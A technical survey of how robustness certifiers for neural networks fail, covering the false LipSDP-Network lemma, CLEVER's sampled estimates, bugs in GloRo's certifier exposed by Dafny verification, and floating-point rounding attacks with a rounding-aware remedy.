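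*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) provides a network small enough to check by hand, with one input x, two hidden tanh neurons and one output. The first neuron receives −x − 1 and the second −x + 1, and the output is the second activation minus the first, minus 0.5. Both layers have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. For LipSDP, suppose both neurons' inputs change by the same amount a, and their activations change by d₁ and d₂. With both multipliers set to 1, the left side of the LipSDP inequality simplifies to a² − (d₁ + d₂ − a)², which is at most a². So ρ = 1 is enough, and the bound is 1. The network's steepest slope is about 0.93, so the bound is valid and nearly exact.

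Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, and LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons, which makes its bound the tightest but requires by far the most computation. The other two variants also take considerable time. For a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer about 8.

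Valid choices within LipSDP can also change the result. Pauli and colleagues note that the slope of the sigmoid function never exceeds 1/4, while the 2019 paper allows slopes up to 1. Both limits give correct bounds, but in a network with three hidden sigmoid layers, using 1/4 makes the bound 4³ = 64 times smaller.

### The false lemma

For each pair of neurons, LipSDP-Network assumes that

(d₁ − d₂)·((a₁ − a₂) − (d₁ − d₂)) ≥ 0

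In words, the difference between the two output changes must lie between zero and the difference between the two input changes. Pauli and colleagues disprove this with two ReLU neurons. The input of the first rises from −1.5 to 0, and its output stays at 0. The input of the second rises from 0 to 1, and so does its output. The input changes differ by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, but the output changes differ by 0 − 1 = −1, so the product is −1.5. (The paper's version of the expression is twice as large and should come to −3. The paper prints −2, but the sign is what matters.)

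The proof misapplies a preliminary lemma. The lemma correctly uses the fact that a line between any two points on one activation curve has a slope between 0 and 1, but it covers only neurons that share a curve through the origin. To apply it to changes in input and output, Fazlyab and colleagues shift each neuron's curve so that its starting point lies at the origin. Neurons with different starting points then have different curves, so the lemma no longer applies. The constraints on single neurons still hold, because each shifted curve still has slopes between 0 and 1. The mistake got through peer review at NeurIPS, where one reviewer called the paper's claims "theoretically justified" (NeurIPS, 2019).

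In the two-neuron network, a₁ = a₂, so the pair constraint becomes −(d₁ − d₂)² ≥ 0, which holds only if d₁ = d₂. The output change is d₂ − d₁, so the program treats the output as constant and accepts any positive ρ. But the output falls from 1.02 to −0.03 as x goes from 0 to π/2.

| Method | Multipliers for n neurons in ℓ hidden layers | Bound for the two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | none | 2 |
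| LipSDP-Layer | ℓ | 1 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | n | 1 |
| LipSDP-Network | n(n + 1)/2 | any positive number |
| Steepest slope, for comparison | | 0.93 |

Typical tests would not have exposed the flaw. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the tightest variant, LipSDP-Network, gave values almost equal to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they used as a simple lower bound. But the false constraints still allow every neuron to have slope 1, and the network then acts like that matrix product. LipSDP-Network therefore can't return less than this norm, so comparing the two will never reveal an error. In the counterexample, the matrix product is 0, so the lower bound is also 0.

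The example in the instructions that Fazlyab and colleagues published with their code has the same weakness. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Network both give 36.482 for it. All its weights are positive, so the neurons' contributions never cancel as they do in the counterexample.

### How later work handled the correction

Pauli and colleagues restated the theorem with one multiplier per neuron and none for pairs of neurons, so LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain valid. The error has a limited effect on the 2019 results because the comparison with other methods on handwritten digits used only these two variants.

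Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, developed a faster version of LipSDP in which a setting τ controls how many nearby neurons the program couples. They proved that the fast version returns the same values as the original and presented the lower values at higher τ as tighter bounds. A footnote added after publication acknowledges the counterexample and states that in general only τ = 0, which is LipSDP-Neuron, certifies the Lipschitz constant. The method for splitting up the computation is still correct, so both versions return the same value, but for τ above 0 that value may not be a bound.

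Only some later work has adopted the correction. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) states LipSDP with a separate multiplier for each neuron and lists only the two valid variants. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives each layer its own multiplier matrix, which rules out coupling between layers. But *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still cites the 2019 lemma for the set of permitted multipliers, and in November 2025 the instructions for the original code still recommended LipSDP-Network as the most accurate method. Someone who switches to LipSDP-Neuron may get a larger constant, and so smaller certified radii, than a paper that used multipliers for pairs of neurons. The new figure is the trustworthy one, but the discrepancy would look like a failed reproduction.

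### CLEVER: an estimate from samples

Semidefinite programs are too slow for large image networks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score called CLEVER that works on networks of any size. The score is based on a correct theorem. Let g be the margin over a rival class at the input, and let L be the largest gradient norm of the margin within distance R of the input. Then no change smaller than both g/L and R can make the rival win. L is a local Lipschitz constant, which covers only inputs near the given one and can be much smaller than the constant for all inputs.

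Finding L is the difficult part. CLEVER draws 1,024 random points from the ball of radius R, computes the gradient norm at each, and keeps the largest. It repeats this 500 times and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. Under extreme-value theory, the maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, can only approach one of three families of distributions, if it approaches any. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end, and CLEVER takes the fitted upper end as L.

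The largest gradient in a sample cannot exceed the largest in the ball, so on its own it underestimates L and overstates the radius, as unfinished power iteration does. Suppose the gradient norm is 10 in one millionth of the ball and 1 everywhere else. There is a 60% chance that all 512,000 samples miss the steep part, in which case the score is up to ten times what the theorem allows. The Weibull fit extrapolates beyond the sample, but only from the sampled gradients, and its estimate can be above or below L. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a sample maximum is unknown. In support of the fit, they report that a statistical test failed to reject the Weibull distribution for nearly all images. This is weak evidence about the extreme end of the distribution, which is the only part that matters for estimating L.

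High dimensions make sampling harder. Weng and colleagues sampled within a radius of R = 5, and small colour images have 3,072 input values. If points are drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball of that dimension, the chance that one lies within 4.9 of the centre is about one in 10²⁷. For one of their networks, adversarial examples were on average only 0.195 from the original image, so practically every sampled gradient came from much farther out.

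Weng and colleagues' own tables include CLEVER scores that exceed the distance to a known adversarial example, which a valid lower bound cannot do. For Inception-v3, a large image network, this happened under Euclidean distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, compared with at most 4% for two other large networks. Weng and colleagues considered the score accurate for most images and described the excess for Inception-v3 as fairly small. However, for a network with one hidden layer, when the target was the runner-up class, the average score was 0.599, while the average distance to the adversarial examples found was 0.262. CLEVER scores therefore do not certify robustness, though they may still be useful for comparing networks.

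### Goodfellow's criticism and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, states the general objection: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." The paper also shows how to make the estimate fail completely. Rounding each pixel to one of 255 levels before the first layer leaves a fragile network almost as easy to fool, but makes its output flat between the steps, so almost every gradient is zero. CLEVER then estimates L as zero and gives the network the highest possible score.

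Rounding is not a Lipschitz function, so CLEVER's theorem does not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. Narrowing the ramps increases the true Lipschitz constant but makes the chance of sampling a non-zero gradient arbitrarily small. With 512,000 samples around a colour image of 3,072 values, the ramps would have to take up less than about a billionth of each rounding step for CLEVER to miss them all. The construction disproves any general guarantee for CLEVER, although no one would build such a network by accident.

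Goodfellow's other, more ordinary examples include a sigmoid neuron with an input so large that a computer rounds its slope to zero, which hides the gradient in the same way. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed. Goodfellow accepts that users who know about the problem may be able to work around it, for instance by removing the rounding step.

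The reply came in October 2018, when Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, made four arguments:

- CLEVER uses the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, which avoids saturation in that last step.
- It computes gradients at many random points, so it probably escapes small regions where a defence has hidden the gradient.
- For rounding and similar steps, the user can apply a known technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The program performs the rounding when it computes the output but ignores it when it computes the gradient.
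- CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input. It computes gradients by backpropagation, so it avoids the numerical trouble of estimating them from small differences in output.

Weng and colleagues tested the third argument on a 121-layer network with 100 photographs. Reducing the colour depth to three bits lowered the average scores by 22% to 28%, and JPEG compression by 19% to 22%. Neither step produced the false increase that Goodfellow had predicted for an unprotected estimate. They concluded that their results resolved the concerns.

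The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that CLEVER can handle a masking step the user knows about, which Goodfellow had largely conceded. The first argument doesn't cover sigmoid neurons inside the network, and the fourth doesn't resolve the rounding example, because backpropagation through a flat step also gives a zero gradient. None of the four arguments shows that the estimate is a bound.

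The same paper proposed a second-order score, based on how fast the gradient changes. Its theorem requires the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives within the ball, and the program estimates this by applying power iteration at random points. Random sampling and power iteration both approach the true value from below, so the new score has the same weakness.

### Showing that a bound is valid

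Current methods try to prove bounds on the tighter local constant. ECLipsE-Gen-Local, by Xu and Sivaranjani, bounds the range of each neuron's input over a ball around the original input and uses that range to narrow the permitted slopes. For example, a ReLU neuron whose input stays positive throughout the ball has slope 1. The method then solves a series of small problems, layer by layer, instead of one large semidefinite program.

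Xu and Sivaranjani prove that their results are upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant. They also compare them with the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's partial derivatives, at the centre of the ball. Where the Jacobian exists, its norm is a lower bound on the same constant, so a result below it would have disproved the method. Their bounds approached the norm from above as the ball shrank. The same check would have revealed the error in LipSDP-Network on the two-neuron example, where the slope at x = −1 is 0.93.

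A misprint can lead a reader to compute a wrong bound even when the proof is correct. The paper's general formulas use p = αβ and m = (α + β)/2 for slopes between α and β. For leaky ReLU, whose slope is either γ or 1, these formulas give p = γ and m = (1 + γ)/2, but the paper prints (γ + 1)/2 and (1 + γ²)/2. With γ = 0.1, no slope satisfies the resulting constraint, and a program using the printed values could return an upper bound close to zero.

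Before blaming the code for a surprising figure, a reimplementer should run it on a tiny network whose exact Lipschitz constant is known. Replacing tanh with ReLU in the two-neuron example and dropping the final −0.5 gives a function that equals 2 up to x = −1, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of norms gives 2, LipSDP-Neuron gives 1, and any method that returns less than 1 does not give an upper bound. The network is also small enough to work through the published formula by hand, and if the formula itself gives less than 1, the theorem is wrong.

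For larger tests, Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, show how to build ReLU networks of any depth with a known Lipschitz constant. They align the direction each layer stretches most with that of the next, and choose signs so that ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the product of the layers' norms equals the constant. They used these networks to test SeqLip, which gives an upper bound only if it solves a hard maximization problem exactly. A greedy version rarely found the correct value.

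These networks can reveal underestimated layer norms, but not the flaw in LipSDP. The norm of their matrix product equals their true Lipschitz constant, so LipSDP-Network cannot return a value below that constant for them. LipSDP-Network passed the test, and Piat and colleagues classed it as a "true" upper bound two years after the counterexample appeared. A useful test set therefore also needs networks with different biases and contributions that cancel.

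## Formal verification and code inspection of a published certifier

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) presented GloRo, a training method with a built-in certifier. GloRo is the best-documented case of a correct theorem implemented in a faulty program. While rebuilding the certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check programs against mathematical specifications, Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the original code certify inputs that are not robust.

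### How GloRo issues a certificate

GloRo uses the sharper of the two conditions that Tsuzuku and colleagues proved. This condition uses the last layer's weight rows instead of the layer's norm, so each pair of classes i and j has its own constant, Lᵢⱼ.

The program then adds an extra class to the network, written ⊥, which stands for "not certified". If class j has the highest of the ordinary scores, the score of ⊥ is

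y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + ε·Lᵢⱼ over all other classes i

The input gets a certificate only if class j also scores higher than ⊥. In the two-input network from the first section, the scores are 3 and 0.2, and the constant for the pair is 3.16. At ε = 0.5, ⊥ scores 0.2 + 1.58 = 1.78, which is below 3, so the input gets a certificate. At ε = 1, ⊥ scores 3.36, so the input does not get one.

Training treats ⊥ as another wrong answer, which pushes the network towards wide margins and low constants. The constants change with the weights, so the program has to recompute them throughout training. It uses power iteration, which is fast.

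### The normalization bug

At every step, power iteration divides its vector by the vector's length to rescale it to length 1. GloRo's code first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless as long as the length is much larger than 10⁻⁹.

Tobler and colleagues show what happens otherwise with a layer that has a single weight of 10⁻⁵. Each step multiplies the vector by the square of the weight, 10⁻¹⁰. Starting from length 1, the program divides 10⁻¹⁰ by 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹, so the new length is about 0.09 instead of 1. After the next step it is about 0.009. The program's final estimate of the norm was 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, which is 5.7% too low. (The textbook formula divides the length of the stretched vector by the length of the original, which would cancel the shrinkage. The program presumably adds the safety term in that division too.)

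The bug's effect can be calculated from σ, the factor by which a layer stretches its input. The vector's length settles at 1 − 10⁻⁹/σ² if σ² is larger than 10⁻⁹ (σ above about 0.00003), and shrinks towards zero if σ² is smaller. At σ = 1 the length is wrong by one part in a billion, which no benchmark would reveal.

Few networks have such small norms by accident, but anyone can produce them deliberately. Tobler and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with no attempt at robustness, reaching 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. In a ReLU network without biases, the two changes cancel exactly because ReLU(x/2) is half of ReLU(x), so the network's outputs and correct Lipschitz constants stay the same. But GloRo runs power iteration only on the layers before the last, so nothing offsets the underestimate in the shrunken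 layer. Fifteen halvings would take a layer of norm 1 below the threshold.

This is the rescaled network from the first section. GloRo's certifier gave it a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58, but 8,682 of the images it certified have adversarial examples at that ε. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 13.2% (1,318 of the 10,000 test images).

An expert might have been suspicious of the reported figure, because the best certified accuracy that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson list for MNIST at the same ε is 62.8%, for a network trained to be robust (*gloro*, their software package's page). A less greedy attacker could stop halving sooner to get a believable figure. Tobler and colleagues describe someone who posts a model online and claims it is robust. A cautious user who downloads the model and runs the published certifier would get the advertised number. Tobler and colleagues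 also warn that the problem can survive GloRo's own robust training if the attacker chooses the initial weights.

The same trick gives a quick test for any certifier of ReLU networks. The tester halves the weights and biases of one layer, doubles the weights of the next, and repeats this twenty or thirty times. The certified radii should stay the same.

### Ties and vanishing constants

Another bug is in the calculation of ⊥. The formula takes the maximum over every class except the winning one. GloRo's code identifies the winning class by its score instead of its position, so it also removes any class tied for the highest score. If all the scores are equal, no classes are left, the score of ⊥ becomes minus infinity, and the code certifies the input at every ε.

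In one of Tobler and colleagues' examples, a network has the scores 0.9x and −0.9x for an input x. At x = 0 the scores tie, and the input is not robust at all, because any negative change, however small, switches the answer. The score of ⊥ at this input should be 1.8ε, which would prevent a certificate for any positive ε.

The error also affects partial ties. Suppose three classes have scores of 5, 5 and 1, every Lᵢⱼ is 1, and ε is 0.3. The correct score of ⊥ is 5.3, but the code excludes both leading classes and computes 1.3. It therefore certifies the input even though two classes tie for first place.

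Exact ties hardly ever occur on ordinary test images, but an attacker who knows the weights can search for one. Tobler and colleagues did this on networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They used gradient descent to find inputs for which every score is zero, and the code certified those inputs at any ε. An attacker would not need to search on these networks, because they have no biases and so an input of all zeros gives scores of zero.

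The remaining defect comes from rounding. Tobler and colleagues built a network with two weights, one positive and one negative, each about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ in size, the smallest a 32-bit floating-point format can store at full precision. The correct constant for the pair of classes is 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸, but GloRo's code computed 0, probably because it squares the weights to calculate a length, and the squares are too small to store. With a constant of 0, ε has no effect in the formula, so the program certified every output at every ε.

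Tobler and colleagues treat the normalization error and the tie error as bugs, and reported both to the developers on GitHub. They consider the rounding problem an inevitable result of floating-point arithmetic. In November 2026, the package's default version was still 1.1.1, which was already the latest in March 2025. Safety CLI's *Gloro* lists two changes in that version: a way to get the largest certified radius, and better gradients for one type of model. Neither would repair the certifier. OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code, dates the last change to the source repository to August 2025, so people who install from source may have newer code than those who use the package.

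Even if all three defects were repaired, power iteration would still produce underestimates. *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) finds that keeping the error below 1% in a standard architecture might take as many as 10,000 steps per layer.

### The certifier in Dafny

A Dafny programmer writes down what must be true before and after each routine runs. Dafny then tries to prove that the code meets these conditions for every possible input, not only those a tester tries, and reports an error wherever it can't.

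Tobler and colleagues' main guarantee concerns a routine that takes a vector of scores, a value of ε and a table of constants. If the routine returns "true" and the constants are valid upper bounds, every input that produces those scores is robust at ε in the Euclidean norm.

The proof that the constants are valid starts with the last layer and works backwards, showing that multiplying a valid bound by the norm of the preceding layer gives a valid bound for the longer network. The program computes the norms by Gram iteration, which approaches them from above. To keep the numbers short, it truncates each matrix entry to 16 decimal places at every step and adds a bound on the resulting error to the norm.

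The program must also never underestimate a square root. It uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for the square root of x with the average of r and x/r. For x = 2, the guesses are 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, none of which is below the true root. The program stops once a step changes the guess by no more than 10⁻¹¹. On the network with two tiny weights, it starts at 1, halves the guess 37 times and returns 7.28 × 10⁻¹². This is about 10²⁶ times the correct constant, but it is a valid upper bound, unlike GloRo's 0.

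The Dafny program also handles ties correctly. It compares the winner with every other class by position and requires each margin to be strictly greater than Lᵢⱼ·ε. A tie gives a margin of 0, so the input gets no certificate, even at ε = 0. The printed code is correct, but one passage in the paper reverses the inequality. A reimplementation based on that passage would certify only inputs that the printed code rejects.

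A proof in Dafny still depends on assumptions. Tobler and colleagues assumed some standard facts of linear algebra without proving them, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. These facts are not in doubt, but if someone had assumed the false lemma behind LipSDP-Network in the same way, Dafny would have accepted it and everything that followed from it. Dafny would have caught the error only if someone had tried to prove the lemma.

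A vacuous certifier would also satisfy the specification, so the proof needs to be accompanied by measurements on real networks.

### Agreement on ordinary networks

Tobler and colleagues trained three networks with GloRo's method and certified the 10,000 test images of each dataset with both programs.

| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
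| Certified accuracy, GloRo | 95.41% | 79.57% | 36.17% |
| Certified accuracy, Dafny | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
| Difference in images | 1 | 3 | 22 |
| Time to compute the constants in Dafny | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | 19 hours |

By the usual standard, this is a very successful reproduction. The program was written from scratch in another language and uses a different algorithm for the norms. On MNIST, Tobler and colleagues used attacks to establish that at most 97.46% of the images were robust. GloRo had certified 95.76%, so the attacks did not contradict its overall figure.

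The Dafny program certified slightly fewer images each time, as expected when GloRo underestimates the norms and the Dafny program overestimates them. GloRo's extra certificates are not necessarily false. For CIFAR-10, the Dafny program used 12 Gram iterations, which can overstate the norm of a layer with 512 outputs by up to 0.08%. Over the whole network, the excess could reach about 0.5%, so some of the 22 images may be robust even though the verified bound is too loose for the program to certify them.

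Murray, who also co-wrote the Dafny paper, found similar agreement between GloRo's own estimates of certified accuracy and a later certifier's real-arithmetic figures. Both were 62.7% on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset with 500,000 test examples, and 75.4% on EMNIST-ByClass, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes.

The figures agree because ordinary networks and test images do not normally trigger the defects. Training does not normally produce a layer with a norm below 0.00003 or weights near 10⁻³⁸, nor do photographs normally produce tied scores. A benchmark averages results over a few networks and a fixed set of images, so an error that affects none of them does not change the average. But soundness must hold for every network and input that the certifier accepts, so one counterexample refutes it.

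How serious the defects are depends on how the certifier is used. The bugs don't undermine the published comparisons as evidence of whether GloRo trains robust networks, but they make the original certifier unsuitable for checking a network from an untrusted source. Tobler and colleagues similarly consider GloRo's code good enough for training, but recommend a verified certifier for networks used where safety or security matters.

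Reading the code was essential to this result. If the researchers had only compared the two programs on the three trained networks, they would have seen differences of at most 0.22 percentage points and probably attributed them to the choice of algorithm.

### The reach of the proof and its cost

The verified certifier handles only dense networks (those in which every neuron receives all outputs of the previous layer) with ReLU activations and no biases. Tobler and colleagues expect biases to be easy to add, since they cancel out of the Lipschitz constant. Convolutional layers would take more work, and they matter because convolutional networks reach much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

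The computation for CIFAR-10 takes 19 hours because Dafny uses exact arithmetic. It stores real numbers as fractions of whole numbers, which avoids rounding but is slow for large matrices. The computation runs only once per network, and certifying an output then takes about 8 milliseconds.

Murray cut the one-off computation time for the same network to 19.5 seconds, on a newer laptop. The new program does the large matrix multiplications in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven limit on the rounding error. It also uses the smaller of two possible matrices, which for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 512 rows and columns instead of 3,072. Each multiplication after the first then needs 1/216 as many arithmetic operations. The resulting norms match those of the Dafny program to within a few parts in 100 billion.

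Verification also takes human effort. Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much work as writing it. Murray used the AI tools Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout the later project, including for the proofs, which the proof assistant Rocq checked. Because Rocq rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, Murray could concentrate on auditing the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems. Errors there would matter most, because Rocq also accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement.

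With AI help, a single author produced machine-checked proofs of every numbered result in a long technical paper. This suggests that such proofs now take less work, but the effort in the two projects can't be compared directly because Tobler and colleagues verified the program itself, while Murray verified the mathematics. The certifier that applies Murray's mathematics is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, also written with AI. Murray checked that the certifier's real-arithmetic part reproduced the Dafny program's outputs exactly on the three image networks. That is good evidence, but GloRo's code also agreed closely with the Dafny program on these networks. A bug that appears only on unusual weights or tied scores could pass this test too.

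The Dafny proof also assumes that the network computes its scores in exact arithmetic. Real networks round after almost every operation, and Murray found inputs for which this rounding makes the verified program's certificates false.

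## Experiments on rounding error

Computers round the results of a neural network's calculations because they normally keep only a fixed number of binary digits for each number. The usual format for neural networks, 32-bit floating point (float32), keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The gaps between the numbers it can store therefore grow with the size of the numbers, from about 0.0000001 just above 1 to 0.0625 near a million.

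### A small signal beside a large number

Suppose a network has one input x and two classes. Its first score is (x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000, and its second score is always 0.01. In exact arithmetic the first score is x, so at x = 0.032 the margin is 0.022. The margin changes at the same rate as x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 and the certified radius is 0.022.

A float32 program gets a different result. It rounds the sum 1,000,000.032 to 1,000,000.0625, the nearest number the format can store, so the first score is 0.0625. At x = 0.031 the sum rounds down to 1,000,000, so the first score is 0 and the second class wins. The two inputs are 0.001 apart, so the certificate is false, even though the theorem is correct and the certifier made no mistake in its arithmetic.

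A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. The computed score jumps by 0.0625 at one point between the two inputs. Inputs on either side of that point can be almost identical, so no useful constant bounds the ratio of output change to input change.

In this example the rounding happens in the network, but it can also happen in the certifier, which may round a Lipschitz constant down or a radius up. GloRo made this kind of error when it computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a network with tiny weights. Verifiers that rely on optimization software have a related weakness, because solvers accept solutions that violate the constraints by up to a small tolerance.

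A certifier can avoid its own rounding errors by using exact fractions, as the Dafny program does, or interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number and always rounds them outwards. Neither method protects against rounding in the network if the certifier assumes that the network computes its scores exactly.

### Earlier demonstrations

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates the robustness question into an optimization problem for a commercial solver. MIPVerify had occasionally given wrong answers in earlier benchmark studies. Jia and Rinard darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the most vulnerable image within ε. They altered that image by random amounts of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel until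 the network's answer changed. They tried this on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five implementations of the network's convolutions, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

These false certificates are for darkened images almost exactly at the limit of what MIPVerify would certify, not for the original test images. CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could get a false certificate from CROWN only by constructing the network's weights themselves.

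An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues designed a neuron that adds a huge number such as 10¹⁷, its negative, and 1. The result is 1 if the 1 is added last, but 0 if it is added earlier, because the 1 is lost to rounding. The network added the 1 last, but MIPVerify's solver did not, so the verifier analysed a network in which this neuron was always off.

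Zombori and colleagues used the neuron as a hidden switch in an MNIST network. Whenever the top-left pixel was brighter than 0.05, the switch changed the network's answer to the next digit. Every test image could therefore be attacked successfully at ε = 0.1, but MIPVerify reported that only 4.38% could, the same figure as for the unmodified network.

They also found that changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion defends against this attack. The two huge weights then no longer cancel, and the switch either stays off permanently or becomes detectable by the verifier. In a network where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected the problem for 98.3% of the test images.

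Ordinary networks and unaltered test images are vulnerable too, but only at the edge of the certified radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, began with linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact radius. They moved each test image towards the class boundary by the computed radius and tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point images. On classifiers that distinguish two handwritten digits, this changed the predicted class for up to 23.24% of test images. However, their program computed the size of each change in floating point and may have rounded it down. When they counted only changes that provably lay within the computed radius, the highest success rate was 0.16%.

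For neural networks, Jin and colleagues used only the more lenient count. β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images, and a mixed-integer solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671. In each case they had set ε to the distance of an adversarial example they had already found, so even a tiny error was enough to produce a false certificate. These rates therefore measure how often rounding produces a false certificate at the boundary, not how far a published certified accuracy is from the true value.

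Interval arithmetic reduced the attack success rate to zero on random linear classifiers. Subtracting a safety margin from the radius does not work in general. Jin and colleagues note that one can easily construct a linear classifier that remains open to attack even after subtracting 0.1.

Randomized smoothing has a different weakness, because adding noise in floating point leaves traces of the original number. Voráček and Hein (2022) demonstrated this in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* with a one-line classifier. It returns 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, with a = 210/255, and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the result is always 1. In floating point it is practically always 1 for noisy copies of a, but it is 1 only 46% of the time for noisy copies of 0. The majority vote is therefore 1 at a and 0 at 0. With 100,000 samples and σ = 0.5, the program certified a radius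 of 1.26 around a, although the vote changes at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

The smoothing theorem relies on the noisy copies of nearby inputs overlapping so much that no classifier can reliably tell them apart, but rounding leaves traces that let a classifier do so. Voráček and Hein used these traces to build a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They also developed a sound version of smoothing that is about as fast as the usual version for images. The two versions gave very similar certificates on ordinary classifiers, so the flaw had made little difference to those results.

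### False certificates from a verified certifier

Voráček and Hein expected rounding to matter very little in networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, because such networks hardly magnify small errors. Lipschitz certifiers also overestimate the constant, which might have left enough margin to cover the rounding error. Murray tested this on the three image networks from the Dafny study, using the Dafny program's Lipschitz constants.

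Murray first searched for false certificates of any radius, however small. The search started from a test image, found a nearby point in another class, and repeatedly halved the distance between them until the network classified the two points differently despite the certifier's guarantee that it would not. Murray stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each network and checked every pair in exact arithmetic. The certificates' radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The standard values of ε for these networks are at least 70,000 times the largest of these radii.

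The second search looked for certified test images with a differently classified neighbour within the standard ε, where both images had ordinary 8-bit pixel values. The attack used 200 gradient steps and five random restarts per image, and found no such pair on any of the three networks. This does not prove that every certificate is true, but it is unsurprising, because a certificate can be false only if the rounding errors exceed both the amount by which the image passed the check and the slack in the Lipschitz bound. In these networks the errors are tiny, and most images pass the check by a comfortable margin.

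Murray then made the rounding errors large, using the same trick as in the two-class example above. In the MNIST network, Murray gave every neuron in the last hidden layer a bias of 1,000,000 and added biases to the output layer to cancel the effect. Biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant, so the certifier's calculation stayed the same, but the difference between the computed and exact scores grew about a millionfold. The biases were 3,000,000 for Fashion MNIST and 4,000,000 for CIFAR-10.

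| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ε | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Refuted certificates, original network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuted certificates, network with large biases | 24 | 204 | 370 |
| Share of that network's certificates | 0.25% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

The refuted certificates were for unaltered test images at the standard ε. The counts are minimums, because the search can miss counterexamples. Checking ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the attack, because accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33% on MNIST and by less than two percentage points on the other two datasets.

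### A certificate that allows for rounding

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds an allowance for rounding. An input x receives a certificate at ε only if, for every competing class,

computed margin at x > L·ε + E₁ + E₂

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. E₁ limits the difference between the computed and the exact margin at x, and E₂ does the same for every other input within ε. The proof takes three steps. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin minus E₁. Moving to another input within ε lowers the exact margin by at most L·ε. The margin that the program computes at the new input can be lower again by at most E₂. If the result is still positive, the answer has not changed.

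In the two-class example, the program computes a margin of 0.0525 at x = 0.032. Rounding a number near a million can change it by up to 0.03125, so E₁ and E₂ total about 0.0625. This exceeds the margin, so the certifier correctly does not certify the input at any ε.

For a real network, the certifier calculates the allowance for rounding error layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by up to roughly its spectral norm, and it adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of its inputs and the number of terms in each sum. The certifier also checks that no value can overflow. Anyone who can test the network before deployment can run it in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and use the measured differences to reduce the allowance.

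The new certifier rejected every false certificate from Murray's searches. On the networks with large biases it certified nothing at the standard ε. The cost on ordinary networks is visible in their certified accuracy:

| Network | ε | No allowance | Worst-case allowance | Allowance reduced by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
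| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
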